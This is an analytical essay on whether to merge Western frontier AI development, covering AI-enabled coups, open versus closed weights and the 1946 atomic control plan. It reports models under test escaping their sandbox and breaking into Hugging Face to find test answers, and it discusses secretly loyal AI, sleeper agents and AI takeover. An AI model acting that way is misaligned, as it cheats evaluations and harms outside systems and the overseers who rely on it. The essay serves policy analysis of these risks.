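Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could replace all these people. Davidson and colleagues use a projection that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If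 AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between one million (10²³/10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³/10¹³) copies of an expert.

The table lists the main routes to a coup in *AI-Enabled Coups*, with a safeguard for each.

| Route | What happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | The army deploys robots that obey one leader, who orders them to seize power | Divide command of the robots among several officials |
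| Secret loyalty | A developer's chief executive has AI build secretly loyal successors, which eventually run military systems | Use AI from several independent developers |
| Hacking | Someone with far better hacking AI takes over or disables the army's robots | Use that AI to secure critical systems first |
| Secret build-up | A company with automated factories quickly makes its own weapons | Put weapons development under government oversight |
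| Political takeover | A head of state uses exclusive AI advice to win elections, prosecute opponents and weaken the legislature | Share strategic AI widely and ban partisan use of government AI |

Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so an army could be vulnerable to one even if it were only partly automated. A group could also take power by political means, without using robots.

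Davidson and colleagues think a single project would make several of these routes easier. No outside developer would know enough to audit its models. The project could use its own AI to audit them, but that AI might have the same secret loyalty. If the government and the army bought everything from one supplier, one hidden flaw could affect all their systems at once. Davidson and colleagues advise governments not to centralise development unless they must do so to reduce other risks.

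They also see a serious risk if several companies compete. Many employees can now use their company's strongest models, partly because they need them for research. Once AI does the research, a chief executive could restrict access to a few people, and outsiders might not know how capable the models were. Merging the companies would therefore worsen an existing danger.

There is little direct evidence for any of this. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, which shows that a basic form of secret loyalty is possible. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this deception was easy to discover, and that it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. The rest of their case consists of scenarios, which are a good reason to take precautions but can't establish how likely a coup is.

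### Harm without a coup

A dominant project could also do harm even if nobody planned a coup. According to one argument, it would be like the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts people who try to use it for good.

According to this argument, people behave decently partly because they depend on others who are about as powerful as they are. A politician needs votes and a company needs customers. Someone who no longer needs anybody has less reason to behave decently, and an organisation with that much power attracts people who want to control it. Even if its leaders remained kind, everyone else would be at their mercy, like slaves with a benevolent master.

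The argument is deliberately one-sided, and it leaves open whether a single project might still be the best available option. It also applies only to a project that is far ahead of everyone else. An American project with a close Chinese rival would not have power over the whole world, though it might still have too much power over Americans.

### Racing and theft with a single Western project

Forethought compared these dangers with what a merger might do for safety. A merger would end the race between American companies, although teams inside the project could still compete.

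The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose that the United States needs 36 months to build AGI and China needs 42. If merging the American companies cuts their time to 30 months, the American lead grows from 6 months to 12, and the project can spend the extra time on testing. But China might respond by merging its own developers. If that cut China's time to 34 months, the American lead would be 4 months, and the American merger would have made the race closer. These numbers are invented, but they show why Forethought could not say whether a merger would increase or reduce racing with China.

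A merger might also fail to speed up American development. A larger organisation could be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects might produce fewer new ideas. China could try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In a 2025 paper, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned that an American attempt to get exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke a Chinese cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*.

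The security of the weights is similarly uncertain. A commenter argued for merging with a simple calculation. If a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single project, the chance against each of three companies might be only 33%, because the thief must divide their effort. But the thief needs only one success, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%.

This calculation assumes that all three companies have equally dangerous models, that the attacks succeed or fail independently, and that a merger does not make the thief try harder. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would, because China would take it as a sign that the United States considered AI decisive. If the thief's chance of success against the single project rose above 70%, merging would make theft more likely. A merged project might also employ more people who could leak secrets. For example, three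 companies might have 100 employees each, while a government in a hurry might hire 1,000 for the merged project.

The authors also question whether the single project needs to be more secure than the companies, as long as the companies are secure enough. In the comments, one of them expected that the US government could protect two to five projects against ordinary operations by the most capable states, and perhaps against their top-priority operations.

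Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. It would make theft harder for both, but China has the skill to try anyway and would have a stronger motive. A merger is therefore more promising for keeping dangerous models from criminals than for protecting an American lead.

### Why Forethought leaned against a merger

Hadshar and Davidson concluded in 2024 that centralising Western development was probably "net bad", though they stressed that they were very uncertain. They had three reasons:

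1. A single project would concentrate power to an extreme degree, and they had seen no plan that came close to limiting it.
2. Concentrated power could lead to permanent dictatorship, or leave most people with little influence over the future.
3. The gains in safety would be small, because China would speed up and because the government could regulate and protect several companies instead.

The third reason looks weaker in December 2026. Hadshar and Davidson considered it "pretty feasible" to regulate the worst effects of the race between American companies, but the White House Accord creates no legal requirements and doesn't make anyone slow down. However, a government that will not regulate AI companies may not run an AI project carefully either. Forethought similarly argues that a good version of either arrangement depends heavily on a competent government.

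Davidson has since moved a little towards centralising. In a later comment, he wrote that some conversations had made him more worried about races. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. This suggests that modestly reducing the number of developers could be worthwhile even if a monopoly is not.

Whether a single project is worth supporting also depends on how likely AI is to take over against everyone's wishes. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their readers did. Suppose that a single project would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth, but add three percentage points to the chance that a small group of people seizes power. The project would lower the chance of an AI takeover by two points if that chance started at 10%, and by eight points if it started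 at 40%. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should oppose the project in the first case and support it in the second.

The two risks may not be separate, though. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anybody who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily have people controlling it. If the AI were misaligned, it could then take power for itself. People who worry mainly about AI takeover therefore also have a reason to prevent coups.

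### More developers, more chances of disaster

In the most substantial reply, a commenter compares each attempt to build AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe AIs and others are misaligned ones. More projects mean more draws. If each draw has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI, five independent draws have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of producing at least one.

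This matters most if one bad AI can do more damage than several good ones can prevent. The commenter thinks it can, because people die easily, terrorists often succeed, and technologies such as engineered pandemics seem to favour the attacker. A safe AI that arrived three months earlier might not help much.

Davidson replied that more projects also means more attempts to solve alignment, and that one success might make the other projects safe too. A successful company could share its solution, or show the others convincing evidence that their own methods were dangerous. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a 40% chance of having solved it. He expects this to hold for the next few years, but thinks it could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

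The commenter doubted that companies would give a valuable solution to their competitors. The commenter also became less hopeful that customers would insist on safe AI after several companies released models that blatantly lied and people used them anyway. Davidson agreed, but did not expect an ordinary government project to do much better.

Both sides' arguments depend on the projects being quite different. If all five companies use similar methods, they will probably succeed or fail together, so the extra companies add less risk than in the urn model, but also fewer useful experiments. The number of draws depends on how many models each organisation trains, as well as on how many organisations there are. A single project that trained a new frontier model every two months would make more draws in a year than five companies that trained one each.

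A single project would be easier to stop. If its researchers saw signs that a model was plotting against them, they could investigate without worrying about an American competitor, and fewer people would have to agree to a pause. Another commenter expected centralisation to slow AI progress massively, which others saw as an advantage because it would give researchers more time to work on safety. The authors accepted this view as reasonable, but did not want a slowdown that came from bureaucracy and also made the project less competent.

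### Keeping a single project in check

A government that wanted a single project could try to limit the project's power. Davidson suggested a strict version of the arrangement in which one project trains the models and competing companies sell them. His "Pre-Training Project" would train the basic models and test them for catastrophic risks. The law would forbid it from doing anything else, and more than five private companies would do the rest. The project also could not charge customers monopoly prices. Forethought also considers restricting a project's right to make money, pay for advertising, lobby politicians or invest in the media.

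This would spread the benefits of AI more widely, but it would not remove the most worrying power. Davidson's plan lets the project build AI agents that do AI research, because it needs them for its own work. A leader could use these agents to pass a secret loyalty from one generation of models to the next. The resellers would also depend on the project for every new model.

Davidson and colleagues add several checks on the people inside the project:

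- Legislative committees and courts, and ideally allied countries, would oversee it.
- No single official could make major decisions alone.
- Several people would review all the code used in training, and separate teams would handle different stages.
- Staff would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several safe places, so that anyone could check later whether somebody had altered the weights.
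- Independent auditors would examine the models and their training data for secret loyalties.
- The project would tell members of all major parties what its models could do and who was using them.
- Whistleblowers would have secure ways to report abuse and legal protection from retaliation.

One objection, which Forethought also raises, is that the project could ignore all this once it was powerful enough. A company loses money if it stops selling good models, even if nobody enforces a rule, but a monopoly could stop sharing its models without losing anything unless someone were able to punish it.

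Davidson and colleagues expect the safeguards to help, even though they accept that a powerful leader could remove many of them. Many leaders might seize power only if it were easy, so removing the easy opportunity would be enough to stop them. Some safeguards are also hard for one person to remove, because a president cannot rewrite a contract alone and other powerful people would resist losing their say in decisions. Leaders might agree to such limits now because they do not know who will be in a position to seize power later.

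These replies are convincing for the project's early years, when it would still need its staff, its suppliers and Congress, but much less so once AI has replaced most of the staff. The checks would last longer if outsiders also controlled something the project needed. Bostrom's idea of placing some of a company's data centres in other countries would do this, as would letting several institutions cut off the project's money or chips.

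### Whether power is already concentrated

Supporters of centralising can reply that a handful of companies already control frontier AI, so a merger would not change much. Davidson and colleagues report that, by April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held first place on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Abecassis and colleagues estimated later that year that the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing power. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, observed in 2024 that customers choose between several AI providers but indirectly pay an even smaller number of cloud companies.

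The market may also become more concentrated without a merger. Frontier AI looks like a natural monopoly, because a model costs a great deal to develop and very little to supply to one more customer. If AI starts to do most AI research, the leading company could widen its lead over the rest.

Forethought doubts that this has to end with one company. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it, two companies can both make a profit. The government could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. The government can control what companies release without merging them, as it showed in June 2026 when it restricted Mythos-class models.

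Merging the last two frontier AI companies would concentrate power much more than earlier mergers, unless the two were already colluding. If five companies become two, each still has a rival that can examine its models, compete for its customers and report its misconduct. A single company would have no such rival. The market's existing concentration is therefore a good reason to protect the remaining competition rather than end it.

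Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to the government's role in particular. In June 2026 he argued against both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares in them or part of their profits. Thierer sees a market as a process of discovery, in which companies try different ideas and customers show which ones work. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also worries about free speech, and thinks broad taxes and general regulations could deal with most concerns about AI.

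This is a good argument against letting officials choose one technical approach for everybody, especially while nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe. It is weaker for the most dangerous experiments, because markets improve through failure and society might not survive the failure of one of these experiments. It also offers little protection against a private monopoly. Chatham House is more worried about monopoly, and wants governments to treat decentralising AI as a goal in itself, much like antitrust policy. It recommends open-source development and public investment, which would create alternatives to the large companies without putting the government in charge of all frontier AI.

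## What open development provides

The third premise of the argument for centralising is that openness benefits ordinary AI, so restricting it would sacrifice a lot for little protection. People disagree about how capable a model can become before publishing its weights does more harm than good, and some critics think closing the frontier would lose the most valuable benefits of openness.

### What people can do with the weights

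Using a closed model normally means sending every request to computers run by the developer or a cloud company. A hospital that has a model's weights can run it on its own machines, without sending patient records to anyone else. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Brooks argues that an open model makes confidentiality a technical fact rather than a promise from the developer.

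Users can also fine-tune an open model for a task or language that its developer neglected, for example to improve its Swahili. Brooks reports that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts show that people experiment a great deal, but they don't show how many of the versions are useful.

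Inspection is a third benefit. An auditor with the weights can study what happens inside the model as well as its answers, and look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to insert backdoors into the code it writes. This is still difficult, because researchers poorly understand the inner workings of these models.

Open models lower prices because any company may run one and sell access to it. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes a market in which several companies host the same model and compete on speed and price, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

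The strongest open models are not always cheap, though. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared the cost of running a standard set of tests on several models. He found that the tests cost 29% less with Moonshot's Kimi K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 79% less with the slightly weaker GLM-5.2.

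Finally, nobody can take an open model away from a user who has downloaded it. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how other programs connected to GPT-3.5. Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that the US government effectively forced two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market in June 2026. A business that had built its product on either model had to find a replacement.

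Most of these benefits do not require the best model. A hospital that wants privacy can often use an open model six months behind the frontier. However, safety research on the most capable systems does need access to those systems, and a customer whose work only a frontier model can do has no open alternative if the supplier withdraws that model.

### How much people use and save

Nagle and Yue made the most careful estimate of the savings. They studied activity from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and earned over 95% of the revenue. Their average price, weighted by use, was about six times that of open models. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' benchmark performance at release and usually caught up within months.

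Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where users had chosen a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. If all these users had switched, they would have saved between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. Across the whole market, estimated at $35.1 billion in one survey, the savings would be about $24.8 billion a year. Other ways of estimating the market's size gave between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

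Users could have saved this money but didn't. Nagle and Yue also calculated the value users already got from open models, by supposing that they all had to switch to closed ones, and found it was only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This smaller figure is a better guide to what users would have lost immediately if open models had disappeared in 2025. It leaves out models that people ran on their own machines or had adapted, and what researchers learn from open models, so the full loss would have been larger.

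The $24.8 billion estimate of savings from switching is probably too high. OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, and the calculation ignores the cost of switching. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that this cost can be significant. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

Use has changed quickly since then. Taboga's estimates, also from OpenRouter, show how use of closed models changed for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four leading American developers.

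| Week beginning | All use (trillion tokens) | The four developers' closed models (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The remaining 77% in July 2026 includes closed models from other companies, so the share of open models was smaller. It is also a poor measure of spending. *State of AI* (2026), a study based on OpenRouter's data, found that closed models tend to get the high-value tasks, while open ones get large volumes of cheaper work. In absolute terms, use of the four developers' closed models grew nearly fortyfold in 18 months.

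Taboga says customers stay loyal to closed models because they are buying a service that includes software tools, fast and reliable computers, and a supplier they can sue, as well as the weights. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it could not serve them all. But large savings can persuade customers to switch. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

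There is much less evidence about what open-weight models contribute to the wider economy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies on this and relied mostly on signs of activity. For example, the software platform GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before.

### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). None of these first signers sold access to a closed frontier model, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026). By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signers, including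 OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

The signers argue that open weights let more people build on AI, strengthen competition and give customers control over their data. They also argue that open weights improve security, because defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use, and many outside researchers can find and fix flaws in an open model. They say relying on a few closed models is risky because somebody could breach them, or the models could fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

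The signers accept that a developer loses control of its weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. In response, they propose tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms" and avoiding "premature restrictions". They also want the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to invest in shared data and tests.

Forlini doubts that the letter's signatories acted on principle alone. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and companies such as Replit, which build products on other people's models, want those models to be cheap. Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason not to sign, because it sells closed models that compete with free ones.

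Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. In his view, stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not protect the public from attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

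Amodei wants to keep powerful chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and make safety tests mandatory for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate at least on biological weapons.

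Amodei and the signers both oppose a ban, value openness for customers and competition, and would deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules. But Amodei disputes their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

This slightly overstates the letter, whose signers wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But their policy depends on something close to the stronger claim. Waiting for demonstrated harm before restricting anything makes sense if defenders gain more than attackers from each new open model. If attackers gain more, waiting is dangerous because nobody can recall the weights, so models have to be tested before release.

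The government has not settled the matter. The White House's voluntary tests do not cover open models so far, but they might if those models' capabilities jumped, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that in November the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage the practice without forbidding it.

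### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides could cite the incident at Hugging Face earlier that month, which Amodei later gave as a reason for slowing down. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the models found a weakness in their closed-off test environment, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tests.

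Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack on 16 July, before the company knew who was responsible. The attackers uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets to run their code on one of the company's machines. From there they collected passwords and other credentials, and over a weekend they moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face's own AI tools detected the unusual activity.

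Hugging Face then had to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first gave the log to closed models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, ran it on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

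The incident supports two of the signers' claims. Keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, since these closed models attacked another company while their developer was still testing them. A defender also needed a capable model that no supplier could stop it from using.

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it didn't refuse to handle attack code, but it will do the same for a criminal, so this example doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers. When the safety organisation SaferAI tested the model, it refused none of the tasks involving computer attacks or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the computer-security test. Users can also get around the refusals of closed models, and Far.ai found hundreds of ways to do this with models from xAI and Google. But the developer of a closed model can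 fix these weaknesses for every user at once.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can respond. Delangue's argument works best for organisations like his own, which has skilled staff and plenty of chips. A small hospital would need somebody else to turn an open model into a defence and install it.

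A developer of closed models could instead relax its safeguards for approved defenders. ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that only a few hundred organisations are approved to use the most capable American models in this way, and that nobody can predict who will be attacked next. Quick emergency approval would partly solve this, but the victim would still have to send sensitive evidence to an outside company. In this case, one of the few possible suppliers had built the attacking models.

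Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it. That model doesn't have to be at the frontier, since GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models in computer security. But a strict rule against dangerous capabilities might have kept GLM-5.2 closed too. People who favour two tiers would therefore have to either accept some open models that help attackers, or give victims another way to get help.

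### Biology

Amodei's counterexample is a pandemic. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon. Defenders would need years to respond, even if they moved as fast as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development.

Defenders can respond faster in computer security than in biology. If someone uses an open model to find a flaw in a browser, the browser's developer can use the same model to find and fix it, then send the fix to most users within days. If someone uses a model to help design a virus, defenders with the same model may get an idea for a vaccine just as quickly, but they still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of people.

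One reply is to stop the attacker at a later step. Brooks points to the companies that make synthetic DNA, which can control who gets dangerous material. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, suggests making laboratory equipment such as desktop DNA printers harder to misuse. He admits this would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less intrusive than controlling all the world's computers. These measures would help against dangerous models of every kind, including stolen ones. But until they are in place, there is reason to delay releasing a model that could help build such a weapon.

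Tests before release can only partly settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, though Amodei says they should settle it. A test can show whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, but not how quickly a country could make a vaccine or how many people would try to attack. Regulators would need to combine the results with a judgement about existing defences, and that judgement would differ between biology and computer security.

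### Critics of a closed frontier

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, rejects the division between a closed frontier and an open lower tier. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, since none of them can be made impossible to misuse. To guarantee safety, a regulator would have to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as a chat window. But insiders at the company that built the model could adapt it, study its workings and use it to build a better one. Their advantage over everyone else would grow, and so would the incentive to steal the weights.

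Howard thinks licensing frontier models would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI stops improving before it becomes extremely powerful. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing would reserve it for a few companies and anyone willing to steal it from them. He fears that such an imbalance of power would end in violence or subjugation. He would rather regulate use by holding people liable for the harm they do and requiring them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

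His point about insiders has become more important since 2023, because AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors. His case for regulating only use has weakened. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Rules that applied only when a company offered its model to customers would have come too late.

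Howard also expects openness to make people safer because most will use AI to create and protect. This is a good reason for optimism where many defenders can share one fix, but it is less convincing where a single attacker can do enormous damage before anyone can respond.

Brooks's essay criticises a position very close to the two-tier proposal. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open model, GPT-OSS, two days before its much stronger closed model GPT-5, while Meta suggested it might keep its most capable future models closed. Brooks saw a consensus forming that frontier models should be closed and weaker ones open. He argues that if frontier AI becomes essential, businesses and public agencies will have to rent it from a handful of companies and won't be able to inspect or control it.

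He wants openness to be the default even at the frontier, with governments restricting a model only if they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk and cannot reduce it in a less burdensome way. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with government testing centres, and document their reasons for releasing the model.

Brooks and Amodei are closer than they seem, since both could accept tests for open and closed models. They differ mainly on what to do when the evidence is uncertain. Brooks would release the model, while Amodei worries that nobody could withdraw it after release. Brooks wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. A year later, an open model could build working attacks on a browser, so his standard might now justify some restrictions.

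### Public research at the frontier

Some critics of concentrated power want to share the knowledge behind frontier AI without necessarily publishing every model. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski takes the danger of AI-assisted weapons seriously but doesn't want a few companies to decide who may do research. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make a model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after complaints, but Konwinski objects that the company thought it had the right to make that decision.

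He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Governments, charities and companies would pay for it. He accepts that its budget could not match those of the largest companies, but hopes this would push researchers towards methods those companies have overlooked.

Asawa and Gonzalez propose similar institutions and focus more on what the institutions would share. They compare these to the patent system, which gives inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how their inventions work, and to medicine, where a company develops a drug but outsiders help decide whether it is safe. Trusted researchers could study a closed model's internal workings in a secure setting, under rules that stop the developer from choosing its own critics. The institutions would also train experts to advise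 governments, which now depend heavily on the companies they are supposed to regulate.

Money is the main difficulty. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and an institution that can't afford one will depend on companies for access. OpenAI and Anthropic also began with public-spirited aims and then needed investors. Asawa and Gonzalez think permanent support from governments, industry and charities could keep a new institution from needing them too, but governments and companies can withdraw their support.

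If the commons trained its own frontier model, it would add another developer to the race and would have to decide whether to publish the weights. If it only studied other developers' models, it could exist alongside a single central project. It would then provide outside experts who understand frontier models well enough to notice misconduct, when a merger would otherwise leave none. The law would have to guarantee their access, because a project without competitors would have little reason to let them in.

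## The 1946 plan to separate dangerous from safe atomic work

Governments have once before considered putting the dangerous part of a technology under a single owner and leaving the rest open. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee's five consultants were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. In March they finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

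### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

Many people at the time wanted to ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to check that countries obeyed. Barnard and colleagues began with this idea but unanimously gave it up. Fuelling a power station involves much of the same work as making a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess the owner's intentions. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on the staff as well as the instruments. They would need to know as much as the people they were watching, but policing other people's plants would not attract good scientists. And a country that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

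The consultants therefore wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own and run all dangerous atomic work instead of leaving it to individual countries. The Authority would also do its own research, even on explosives, so that it could recognise new threats. Inspection would become easier because any plutonium plant owned by a country would be a violation, whatever its purpose. This is an argument for centralised development over supervised competition, based on doubt that inspectors could keep up with rivals who were hiding something.

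But the consultants wanted some atomic work to stay outside the Authority's control. They thought a complete monopoly would be so irksome that people might stop supporting the security measures as well. Open work would also keep the Authority's experts in touch with outside scientists and protect it from becoming an inbred bureaucracy.

### How they sorted atomic work

Anyone who wanted an atomic bomb had to solve three main problems: obtaining raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction), and turning either into a weapon. The Acheson-Lilienthal report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of these problems, or would do so after subtle changes to the plant. It classed an activity as safe if it could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intended and even with very little supervision.

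| Activity | Side | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Produces uranium-235 |
| Running reactors that make plutonium and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Produces plutonium |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Leads directly to a weapon |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Safe | Contributes nothing to a weapon |
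| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Involves too little material, of the wrong quality |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, with some supervision | Diverting the fuel would be slow and conspicuous |

The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones because only the Authority's plants could make the fuel for a safe power reactor. As a by-product, those plants would generate about as much electricity as the safe reactors. The consultants therefore expected the Authority to control about half of all atomic power, and countries and companies to compete over the other half.

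### Denaturing

Large power reactors could go on the safe side only because the consultants expected their fuel to be denatured. Denaturing means mixing a bomb material with another isotope of the same element. The mixture still works as reactor fuel, but it couldn't be made into an effective explosive by the methods known in 1946. Isotopes of an element differ in weight but share the same chemistry, so ordinary chemical methods can't remove the added one. A country would need a separation plant like the wartime one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but smaller. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Time magazine called the statement on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report.

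The State Department published the report on 28 March. Some of the public misunderstood how much safety denaturing could offer. In response, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, called together some of the project's leading scientists. On 9 April the State Department released a statement from twelve of them, including Oppenheimer.

The scientists still expected denaturing to help but said it could not provide adequate safety by itself. With some materials, it would make a bomb much weaker but not impossible. A country would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs, but would need only some months if it already had the plants. It would be unwise to count on even a year's warning without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

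Under the original test, an inspector could classify a reactor by examining it and its fuel. After the scientists' statement, the same reactor was safe only if its owner had no separation plant hidden elsewhere, so the inspector had to know about the whole country. The consultants had partly expected this kind of trouble, and had warned that the line between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed" and that nobody should trust an agency that was not qualified to keep re-examining it.

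The fuel in most of today's nuclear power stations contains only a few per cent uranium-235, and nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who study the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, are therefore too sweeping about uranium when they say that denaturing is not technically possible at all. But the protection that low-enriched fuel offers still depends on knowing who has enrichment plants.

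### How the plan failed

The United States did not present the consultants' plan unaltered. Its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission was Bernard Baruch, a financier who refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the report. On 14 June 1946, as Williams (2005) recounts, he told the Commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Zaidi and Dafoe describe his main changes:

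- No member of the Security Council could use its veto in atomic matters.
- Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable.
- Private industry, instead of the Authority, would mine and refine uranium.

Mining had been the first activity on the consultants' dangerous list. Baruch may have moved it to keep the industry in private hands. If so, commercial interests changed the line between dangerous and safe work after three months.

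The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to disarm first, and it refused. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Their abstentions were widely understood as a veto.

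Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any handover had to happen in stages, and each stage favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States committed itself. Monitoring posed a similar problem, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb.

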